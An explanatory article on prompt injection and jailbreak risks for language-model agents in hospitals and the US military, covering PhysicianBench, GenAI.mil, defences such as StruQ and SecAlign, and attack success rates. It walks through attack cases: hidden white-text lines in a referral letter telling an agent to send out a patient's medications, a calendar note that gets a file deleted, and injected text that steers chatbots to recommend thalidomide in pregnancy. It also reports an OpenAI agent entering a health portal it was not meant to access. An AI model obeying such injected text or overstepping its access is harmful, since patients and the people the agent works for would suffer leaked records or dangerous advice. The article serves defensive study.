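# Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Risks of Language Models in Military and Medical Systems

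## Where language models are used in hospitals and armed forces

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are two ways to make a language model act against the purposes of the people who run it. In prompt injection, an attacker's text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid. An attacker can do either without breaking into a computer, by supplying input that is usually text but sometimes speech or an image.

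The danger is greatest in language-model interfaces, which let a person query or command another system in ordinary language. A physician might use one to ask for a patient's last potassium value, and a supply officer might use one to find the regulation that covers a shipment. A manipulated model can mislead its reader, and if it is connected to a patient database, a pharmacy's order system or a motor, it can also disclose records, place false orders or move equipment.

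### What the model reads and what it can set in motion

A language model takes text as input and produces more text. In a working product, the input comes from several sources. The developer writes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions that precede every conversation. The user types a message. Many products add retrieval, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the input before the model answers. If the model has already called other software, the input also includes the output of that call, known as a tool result. The product joins all of this into one input and labels the source of each part.

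A language model can only output text, so it cannot open a file or write a prescription itself. Some of that text may be a tool call, which is a request that names a function and gives its arguments in a fixed format. A program outside the model parses the request, runs the function with the program's own access rights, and adds the result to the model's input for the next turn. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of steps by calling tools in this way.

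The program that runs an agent can be quite small. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents do physicians' work, uses one written in about 300 lines of Python. At each turn, the program sends the model the system prompt, the task, everything that has happened so far and a description of 14 tools. If the response contains no tool call, the program treats it as the final answer and stops. Otherwise it runs each call, appends the results and sends everything to the model again, for up to 100 turns. It cuts any result longer than 10,000 characters, returns errors to the model as text, and stops when the same call has produced the same result five times in a row. These measures protect against an agent that gets stuck, but they don't check whether an action is safe or whose words prompted it.

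### A medication order, step by step

Hospitals keep their charts in electronic health records, and FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the standard interface through which other software reads and changes them. FHIR divides a chart into typed entries, such as a Condition for a diagnosis, an Observation for a lab value, and a MedicationRequest for a drug order. A program reads an entry by sending a GET request and adds one by sending a POST request. Major health record vendors, including Epic, support the standard, so an agent that can use one FHIR server can use most of the same methods on another.

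The agents in PhysicianBench work on a FHIR server that holds altered, de-identified charts from Stanford. Nine of their 14 tools search the chart. Four create entries in it (a medication order, a request for a test or referral, an appointment, or a message to a named recipient), and one writes a file.

Liu and colleagues describe in detail one run in which an agent made an ordinary mistake, with no attack involved. The agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, acted as an endocrinologist whose patient, a 69-year-old woman, had written through the hospital's online portal about fatigue and unstable blood pressure. In a run of 44 tool calls, it retrieved her diagnoses, 13 active medications, 50 lab results and vital signs, then searched her clinical notes. A record of a telephone call stated that her adrenal insufficiency was secondary, a form in which the body still makes the salt-regulating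 hormone aldosterone. The agent nevertheless wrote a management plan that called the disease primary and recommended starting fludrocortisone, a substitute for aldosterone that she did not need and that can cause high blood pressure and fluid overload.

That plan went into a text file, but when a task calls for a prescription, the agent also calls the tool that creates a MedicationRequest and fills in the patient, drug, dose and frequency. The framework turns the call into a POST request, the server stores the order in the patient's chart, and the model receives a confirmation as a tool result. The benchmark's grading code queries the server for an order with the right drug, dose and frequency, and uses the date to distinguish the agent's orders from those already there. The loop Liu and colleagues describe has no step where a clinician signs the order, though a hospital could add one.

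Hospitals have little reason to give write access to agents that do this work badly, so the agents' competence affects the risk. The benchmark has 100 tasks adapted from real consultations, which need 27 tool calls on average. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5 from April 2026, completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt and an estimated 28% in all three of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32% in a single attempt, and the best open-source model completed 19%. About half of the failed checkpoints were errors of clinical reasoning. Just under a fifth were failures to act, usually because the agent wrote the right action in its note but never placed the order. These results cover models from a single spring and will date quickly. The tests also used charts without hostile text, so they don't measure how the same agents behave under attack.

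### GenAI.mil and other military systems

The United States Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, opened a portal called GenAI.mil in December 2025. It offers commercial language models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The first was Google's Gemini for Government, and on 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Anthropic's Claude was also due to be added, but the company wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to allow any lawful use. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled against that designation in late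 August.

All three products are accredited for Impact Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest authorization for environments that store and process sensitive but unclassified data. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said on 22 September that the department would also put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks and into Special Access Programs, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

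Officials' count of users rose from 1.1 million in February 2026, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, to 1.2 million in April. It had passed 1.6 million by 26 June, according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026), and 1.7 million by 31 August, according to MeriTalk.

Officials have given conflicting usage figures. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the platform at least once and about half a million used it more or less daily. Two days later, Graham (2026) reported a top official's figure of more than 2 million users in one week. The platform cannot have had more users in one week than in total, so either the officials were counting different things or Mazol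 was repeating the total from August. It seems safe to say that more than half of the workforce has tried the platform and that a much smaller group depends on it.

Staff also build agents on GenAI.mil. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) quotes an official who said in April that staff had made 100,000 in about two weeks, and by late June CDAO wrote of hundreds of thousands. These counts don't show what each agent can access, and many agents may do little more than fill in a travel form. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain described a more useful agent that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

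The material that enters the platform matters more to an attacker. CDAO announced at the launch that Gemini for Government uses retrieval and is "web-grounded against Google Search", which it presented as a way to prevent invented answers. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) also lists file uploads and retrieval from documents that users supply. BGR reports that some service members complained early on that cached search results, included by default, could corrupt the platform's answers. The Impact Level 5 accreditation does not resolve that concern, because it covers the environment that holds the data, and a web page or a contractor's file enters that environment by an approved route whatever its contents.

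By November 2026, CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website no longer named any official below its top two. Spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform the Pentagon uses for command and control, battlefield awareness and intelligence fusion.

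### Four degrees of exposure

A chatbot for recruiters and an agent on a battlefield network both count as military AI, so the label is little help in judging what an attacker could do with either. It is more useful to rank systems by the furthest effect that the model's output can have through software alone. This ranking has four degrees, the last of which involves an actuator, a device that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor, a pump or a weapon release.

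| Degree | What the output can do | Medical case | Military case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advises | Put words in front of a reader | Answers to health questions, without a chart | Chatbot on recruiting rules |
| 2. Reads data | Fetch non-public records | Questions answered from patient charts | GenAI.mil over users' files and policy documents |
| 3. Writes data or orders | Change a record, place an order, send a message | The PhysicianBench agent | Army Cyber Command's agents |
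| 4. Drives a machine | Move an actuator | Infusion pump that takes its rate from a tool call (hypothetical) | Drones that take spoken commands (a contest) |

Requiring a person to approve an action first is a safeguard that can exist at any degree, and it does not move a system to a lower one. The degrees also do not rank systems by how much harm they can cause. Advice that gives the wrong dose can kill a patient if a tired reader follows it, while a hijacked scheduling agent at the third degree may only mix up appointments.

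The boundary of the first degree is not sharp. HealthBench, which Liu and colleagues discuss as a forerunner of their own test, clearly belongs there because it grades model answers in 5,000 health conversations and gives the model no tools. The Army's Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, is a less clear case because it reads from a library of approved guidance. It still fits the first degree because the library is curated and contains procedures, not applicants' files. An attacker who got the chatbot to recite all of it would obtain only those procedures.

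FHIR-AgentBench is a medical example of the second degree, since it tests whether a model can answer 2,931 clinical questions from patient data and doesn't involve creating orders. In June 2026, GenAI.mil took over a search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents as part of the Pentagon's AI strategy, and its reach is likely to widen. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that a senior official described the platform as a way to bring models to repositories that staff could not use effectively before. Reading across many sources carries its own risk, which Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom illustrated for MeriTalk with a hypothetical model that has maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. If asked which units will struggle in the next 60 days, the model could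 produce an assessment of weakness that no single document contained.

At the third degree, the military example is inferred from the kind of work described. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank told a conference on 12 October 2026 that Army Cyber Command was building agents to help "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He did not specify which changes an agent can make, but work of that kind involves changing things. For now a human checks all of the agents' work, and the command decides week by week what to let them do alone. The Army was also about to pick two companies to develop agents that detect malicious activity on its networks and respond to it autonomously. The third degree begins with writing to a record that others rely on, even if nothing is ordered. The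 fludrocortisone plan was a text file, not an order, but if the same words went into the chart, the next clinician or agent would read them as part of the patient's history.

The medical cases at the second and third degrees come from test environments. They show what an agent can do through a hospital's standard interface, but not how many hospitals allow it. Utah does have a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. There is even less evidence for the fourth degree, only one hypothetical and one contest. Maven would belong to the fourth degree if one of its tool calls could release a weapon, but if officers read its output and issue their own orders, it stays at the second or third, however grave the consequences.

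### Who the attacker may be

An outside attacker has no password and cannot edit the system prompt or add a tool, so they have to get text or images into the model's input. Different attackers have different ways to do this.

Patients have the most natural access to what an agent reads. The PhysicianBench case began with a message through the portal, and in a live system an agent may well read such a message word for word. The patient's words also reach the chart indirectly, as they did in the telephone note, although a clinician who paraphrases will usually filter out anything strange. If the agent has the four tools that create entries, text from the patient could lead it to create an order, a referral, an appointment or a message in a single step. The patient may want something for himself, such as a controlled drug, or may want somebody else's record.

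The sender of a document doesn't need any relationship with the patient. Referral letters and outside reports end up in the chart, and a search for clinical notes can bring them into the model's input. In the military, a staff member can similarly upload a supplier's file to GenAI.mil for a summary. Through instructions in the document, the sender can reach anything the reader's session can access, often without knowing in advance what that is.

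A hostile state can do all of this with more patience and money. It can also publish web pages in the hope that a grounded search will pick them up. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a defense official who liked Gemini for "scraping certain sources". Moving to a classified network closes off part of the open web but does not remove the problem, because intelligence work includes reading what adversaries wrote, and a model used to summarize captured documents or intercepted messages has to take that text as input.

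An attacker can also control what a camera sees. A printed sign or a marking on a vehicle becomes input as soon as a model processes the image, and the person who put it there needs no account or network connection. This attacker matters most at the fourth degree, where the image may steer a machine, but lower degrees are also exposed. For example, GenAI.mil can reportedly analyze drone footage, and people below the drone have some control over what it films. PhysicianBench provides no evidence on this kind of attack because its agents receive only text, and Liu and colleagues leave images to future work.

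## What prompt injection and jailbreaking are, and why they persist

Patients, letter writers and hostile states can all get text into a model's input. This becomes an attack only if the model acts on the text against the wishes of its user, its developer or the company that trained it. The kinds of attack differ in who wrote the text and whose instruction the model disregards because of it.

In direct prompt injection, the user writes text that makes the model disregard the developer's instructions. For example, if a hospital's system prompt confines an assistant to booking appointments, a user who persuades it to draft a job application has carried out a direct injection, even though the application is harmless. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places text in material that the model later reads, and the text makes the model disregard the instructions of the user, the developer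 or both. In a jailbreak, the user also writes the text, but the resulting output usually breaks a rule set by the provider, the company that trained the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, separates direct from indirect injection in the same way. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes injection from jailbreaking by the parties involved. A jailbreak involves a trusted provider and an untrusted user, while an injection involves a trusted provider, a trusted developer and an untrusted data source. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by who is harmed. Jailbreaks mostly produce content that could harm the public, while injections harm particular users by leaking their data, deleting their files or sending emails in their name.

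The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking matters because a defence against one may not work against the other. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful content, but Chen and colleagues point out that an injected instruction can look benign. For example, "Book a follow-up appointment" does damage only when an outsider gets it carried out in the wrong patient's chart.

Writers often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes jailbreaking tests, in which the attacker played a user who kept rephrasing a refused request. Readers should therefore first check which attack a success rate measures.

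### Five test cases

Suppose a patient asks a hospital chatbot how to alter an opioid prescription, and it refuses. The request is not an attack merely because the rules forbid the answer. If the patient then recasts the question as a scene in a novel and gets the method, that is a jailbreak. The definitions of direct prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap when the forbidden answer is harmless in itself. For example, if the hospital's system prompt forbids the chatbot to name any dose, and a patient gets it to name the standard dose of paracetamol, she has overridden the developer's instruction, as in direct injection, and obtained what the rules forbid, as in a jailbreak. Either term is acceptable if the writer makes clear whose rule the model broke.

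**A referral letter contains hidden instructions.** A private clinic sends a hospital's cardiology department a referral letter as a PDF. The cardiologist asks the hospital's agent to summarize it and file the summary in the patient's chart. The agent has tools like those in PhysicianBench, so it can search charts, create orders and send messages. Somebody has added a few lines to the letter in white type on a white background, telling the agent to take a further step, such as sending the patient's medication list to an outside address. The cardiologist can't see these lines, but the program that extracts the PDF's text ignores colour, so the model receives them with the rest of the letter.

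If the agent takes the extra step, this is indirect prompt injection, because a third party wrote the lines and the cardiologist asked only for a summary. This is true whether the referring doctor added the lines or someone altered the file on its way. The cardiologist may never find out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which nearly every attack had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer to count as a success. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails. A spoofed marketing email led the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which looked normal.

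An honest referral letter also contains instructions. The referring doctor may write "please repeat his potassium within a week", meaning it for the cardiologist. If the agent orders the test without its user asking, it has followed a third party's instruction, although nobody attacked it. A hospital therefore cannot solve the problem by stripping every instruction from incoming letters, because referral letters exist largely to make requests.

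Suppose an attacker adds a forged national guideline, which gives twice the safe dose of a blood thinner, to the library that a hospital's language model searches. A doctor asks what dose the guidelines recommend, and the model repeats the forged figure. This is deception and not prompt injection, because the model did what the doctor asked but used a false source. If the document also tells any software that reads it to leave other sources out of the answer, and the model complies, the attack is also indirect prompt injection.

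Guidelines are hard to classify because they consist of instructions, and the developer wants the model to rely on them. The most useful test is whether the model did something other than the task it was given. Nasr and colleagues found an attack in which a calendar note described deleting a certain file as routine company policy whenever somebody moved a meeting. The user had asked only to move a meeting, so the deletion counts as injection, even though a new employee might have believed the note.

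Suppose somebody changes a potassium result in a patient's chart from 3.1, which is low, to 4.1, which is normal. A doctor asks the agent whether the patient needs a supplement, and the agent answers no. This is deception, because the altered number contains no instruction and the agent followed the doctor's. A human reader would have made the same mistake, and so would a model that never obeyed outside text. The remedy is to control who can change results and check where they came from.

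In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a health portal in Australia. This was a failure of the agent's own conduct rather than prompt injection or a jailbreak, because no outsider had written text to redirect it.

### The argument that the flaw may be permanent

On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organizations on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, the centre's technical director for platforms research, identified only as David C, argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. The article addresses security professionals who assume they have met this problem before and know how to fix it.

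The older problem concerns SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a clinic's website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can change the command and perhaps read or alter the whole database. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, in which the program sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database engine can then treat that text only as a surname to look up, even if it contains SQL.

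David C's argument that prompt injection is different can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. An application joins the developer's instructions and outside content into a single prompt, then treats the response as if a firm boundary separated them.
2. The model handles the whole prompt in one way. It predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens so far.
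3. Nothing in that process enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Detectors, special training and markers around the data all try to lay the distinction over a technology that does not contain it.
4. SQL injection could be fixed at the root because a database engine does handle instructions and data differently, and parameterized queries make it keep them apart.
5. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was, and developers should work to make attacks less likely and less damaging.

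The first two premises describe how these products work, and few specialists would dispute them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, supports the third premise, also concluding that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

The step to the conclusion is weaker. Nothing in next-token prediction forces a model to close brackets or answer in the language of the question, yet models learn to do both almost without fail. They might similarly learn to ignore orders in a letter. The premises do establish that this would be a learned tendency with some rate of failure, whereas a parameterized query rules out the failure by construction. David C is similarly cautious, writing that there is "a good chance" of no proper fix.

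Chen and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same history in the StruQ paper. They trace injection back to early payphones, which sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice. A phone hacker known as Captain Crunch found that he could make free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into the handset. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Chen and colleagues see the same flaw in prompt injection and propose a similar fix, an interface that takes instructions and data separately. The comparison is imperfect because both streams still end up in the same neural network, where only training keeps them apart.

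David C also worries that developers are repeating the history of SQL injection by putting language models into most applications before designing for prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites but before most of them had mitigated the risk. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. Few serious cases of prompt injection have come to light so far. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported that in August OWASP, an organization that publishes rankings of software risks, again ranked prompt injection first on its list for language models.

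### The inherently confusable deputy

David C suggests comparing prompt injection instead to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The agent in the referral-letter example is one. The author of the hidden lines has no right to open a chart at the hospital, but the agent does. If the agent sends out the medication list, it uses the hospital's access for an outsider, and the hospital's system receives only a permitted request from a permitted program.

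Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who is behind each request and apply that person's rights. A language model cannot do this reliably. Its tool calls have the same form whether they stem from the cardiologist's request or from the hidden lines. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that no repair will make safe to trust with privileges.

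Developers should therefore assess the damage from a successful injection as if the attacker had the agent's tools. David C endorses a rule, from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have only a party's privileges while processing that party's information. The agent could then summarize the letter, but it could not open other charts or send messages in the same step. This makes the agent less useful for filing a referral, because it is not allowed to look at the chart. David C accepts that drawback and favours deterministic safeguards, as in CaMeL and related designs, where ordinary code limits what a system can do whatever the model outputs. He writes that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

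### Training a model to resist

The best reply to the NCSC is that a hospital does not need a mathematical guarantee against injection. It already relies on staff who can be fooled, and if developers can make injection rare enough, the missing boundary may not matter much in practice. StruQ and SecAlign are two attempts by university and industry researchers to make injection rarer.

StruQ has a front end and a specially trained model. The front end takes the developer's instruction and the outside data as separate inputs, puts reserved markers between them, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. Without this deletion, an attacker could write a marker into a referral letter to make the model treat the data as finished and the next lines as a new instruction from the hospital.

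The markers have no effect until a model is trained to use them. Chen and colleagues start with a base model, which can continue text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. They train it on ordinary examples and on attacked ones, in which the data contains an extra instruction that the model should ignore. If x is an attacked input and y_w is the answer to the real instruction, the training minimizes −log p(y_w | x), which falls as the model gives y_w a higher probability.

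On models from the Llama and Mistral families, this training cut the success rate of every handwritten attack tested to below 2%. Attacks written by a search algorithm succeeded more often. One of these, GCG, uses the model's gradients to find an effective string of characters. It still succeeded 58% of the time against the trained Llama model, down from 97%.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traces this weakness to the training objective. A language model can give a vast number of answers, so making the correct one more likely may do little to lower the probability of the one the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore trains the model on examples that each contain an attacked input, the answer to the real instruction, and the answer to the injected instruction. It makes the first answer more likely relative to the second through preference optimization, which developers also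 use to make chatbots more agreeable or less harmful. No human has to judge which answer is better, because each instruction's position in the input shows whether it is real or injected.

SecAlign reduced the success of handwritten attacks to 0% and of most search-based attacks to below 10%, although its training used only two simple kinds of attack. This suggested that the model had learned something more general than how to resist those two kinds. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), which set out to break both defences, also describes SecAlign as resisting almost all injections generated by GCG. Larger developers have adopted related ideas. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini (2024) to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks the output of tools.

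Input filters are another defense. A separate model, usually much smaller, reads each incoming text and blocks it if it resembles an attack. A hospital can add such a filter without retraining anything. David C warns against the crudest kind, a list of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

### How well current models resist

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that runs attack contests, maintains a benchmark of indirect injections that worked in earlier contests, and both Anthropic and OpenAI report results on versions of it. The table gives the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts. Anthropic's figures are as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

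| Model | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both columns with different results, so the two companies did not run identical tests, and Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. If Astra also scored somewhat better on Anthropic's version, as Sol did, it would probably still trail Opus 5, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

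Other results from the developers look better still. OpenAI reports that the share of attacks resisted in its internal tests of indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. Those tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so the model may have learned to resist GPT-Red's methods in particular. For agents that operate a web browser, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 test scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's own software. Both companies had a commercial interest in these results.

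Independent tests have mostly covered slightly older models and have found higher attack success rates. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection from October, found that attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the outcome and 15.4% when fixed rules did. Newer and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5 and 12.6% against GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. A weak model may do well on such a test partly because it cannot carry out the attacker's steps. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeed on leading models from every provider, though it has an interest in saying so.

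The best indication of the problem's scale comes from a contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in scenarios that included healthcare tools. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation and knew which tool call they had to provoke. Few real attackers would have this information, so the organizers regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind. Still, some attacks succeeded against every model, including a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained with an improved version of SecAlign.

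Jailbreaks remain easier when the attacker can keep talking. Cisco's researchers tested 15 commercial models with single requests and with conversations in which the attacker reframed a refused request, adopted a persona or escalated gradually. SC Media reports that single requests succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 3.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, while the longer attacks succeeded 24.7% and 16.2% of the time. The rate for Grok 4.1 Fast reached 88.3%, but fell to 43.5% when the testers switched on its reasoning mode. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that no public benchmark or model card the researchers reviewed showed differences of this kind between settings. Three Amazon models did worse on single requests than in conversations. Cisco tested the models without the extra filters that a finished product may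 have, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many of these tests replay a fixed set of attacks, or use an attacker who knows nothing about the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who studied the defence first. They found that none was robust. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

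Their automated attacks all work as a loop. A program proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the most promising to write the next batch. In one version, a language model writes the candidates and is trained on the scores by reinforcement learning. In another, a search program mutates and selects them. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

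StruQ failed in every case Nasr and colleagues tried. Many of the successful attacks imitated a message from the system's developer, which the training was supposed to make harmless. Meta's version of SecAlign had let through 2% of the attacks in a standard test, and the search program raised that to 96%. Three of four input filters let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%, partly because many successful texts did not look like attacks. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block many honest letters. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they stop unsophisticated attackers and use few resources.

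The study is limited evidence against the 2026 figures. Its attackers had generous computing power and, in the filter tests, saw the filter's confidence score after each try. Someone who posts a single letter to a hospital gets no such feedback. The study also predates the current models. According to its discussion of earlier work on image recognition, training can give meaningful robustness if the attacks adapt during training, which is roughly what OpenAI does with GPT-Red. The past year's improvement may therefore be real and not just a matter of better scores on old tests.

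Training on more attacks does not guarantee resistance to prompt injection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported research in November in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. It also warned that a large collection of recorded attacks may be mostly one attack repeated.

The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 still depends heavily on the attacker. Replayed attacks from Gray Swan's contests succeeded on 0.5% of single attempts. Shade, an adaptive attack program from the same company, succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, according to VentureBeat, and on 2.09% with extra safeguards. The settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but the adaptive rate without safeguards is about 14 times the rate for replayed attacks. The lower rate measures how the model handles known attacks, so a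 buyer who sees only that number learns little about how the model would handle a determined opponent.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even a low success rate can amount to near certainty over many attempts. Let p be the chance that one hostile document succeeds, and let n be the number of hostile documents the system reads. Each document fails with probability 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

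1 − (1 − p)^n

A value of 1% for p is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded at that rate in a test by Anthropic, and describes the rate as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. With p = 1% and n = 500, the chance that every attack fails is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.3%. That chance passes 50% at only 69 documents. With p = 0.2%, the single-attempt figure for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of at least one success over 500 documents is still 63%. To keep it below 1%, the hospital would need a model that lets through about one attack in 50,000.

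In this formula, n counts only hostile documents, so a cardiology department that receives 500 referral letters, one of them hostile, has n = 1. The calculation applies to an attacker who can send material in bulk, or to a large organization over several years. A military system that reads intercepted messages or the open web could receive 500 hostile documents much sooner than a clinic.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and published results show that this is often false. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that when it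 operated a computer through a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200. The formula would give practically 100% for 200 attempts.

This is probably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, so further attempts at the hard ones rarely help. In the contest, nobody broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted. In an extreme case, a hidden instruction might always work in one hospital's system out of 100 and never in the others. The average success rate would then be 1%, but an attacker who sent 500 copies to one randomly chosen hospital would still have only a 1% chance of success. Sending the same document again adds little in any scenario, because a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again.

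Defenders can also stop an attacker partway through a series of attempts. An attacker usually needs several tries to refine an attack, and David C advises organizations to log failed tool calls, which may reveal the early tries. If a hospital notices the third of 500 hostile letters and blocks the sender, it won't receive the rest.

Attempts also fail to be independent in other ways that help the attacker. An attacker who sees the model's responses can improve each attempt, as the jailbreakers in Cisco's tests did, so p rises as n grows. An attacker can also test attacks elsewhere before using them on the target. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model in the test, at rates between 44% and 81%. A hostile state could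 therefore spend months testing letters on a commercial model that anyone can rent, then send one with better than even odds of working to every hospital that uses the same model.

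## Attacks that change medical advice

At the first degree of exposure, a language model only shows text to a reader, so an attack can injure a patient only if someone believes the text and acts on it. Tests of such attacks differ mainly in what they assume the attacker can alter: the patient's message, a document, a medical image or the product itself. Even an attack that works every time is useless to someone who can't insert the text where it needs to go.

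### Altering the patient's question

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun et al., JAMA Network Open, 2025) simulates a chatbot that advises patients directly. The attacker can change a patient's message before it reaches the model, for example through a malicious browser extension. The patient never sees the added text, but the model receives it as part of her message. Training a model to prioritize the user's instructions over text in retrieved documents therefore gives no protection.

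The main experiment had 12 scenarios, each a conversation of six turns. When the patient asked for treatment in the third turn, a program added the attacker's text to her message. In the milder scenarios, this text used details of her case to steer the model towards treatments such as red ginseng for diabetes. In the most dangerous ones, it cited invented meta-analyses or guidelines in favour of treatments such as thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, though thalidomide causes severe birth defects. The researchers ran every scenario three times on each of three models, with and without the attack, for a total of 108 attacked dialogues and 108 clean ones. An attack counted as successful if the model recommended the unsafe treatment in its next answer.

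The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%), compared with 4 of the clean ones. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it in every attacked dialogue, and Claude 3 Haiku in 30 of 36. In 75 attacked dialogues (69.4%), the model was still giving the unsafe advice two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety. All three were small, cheap models that have since been replaced by newer ones.

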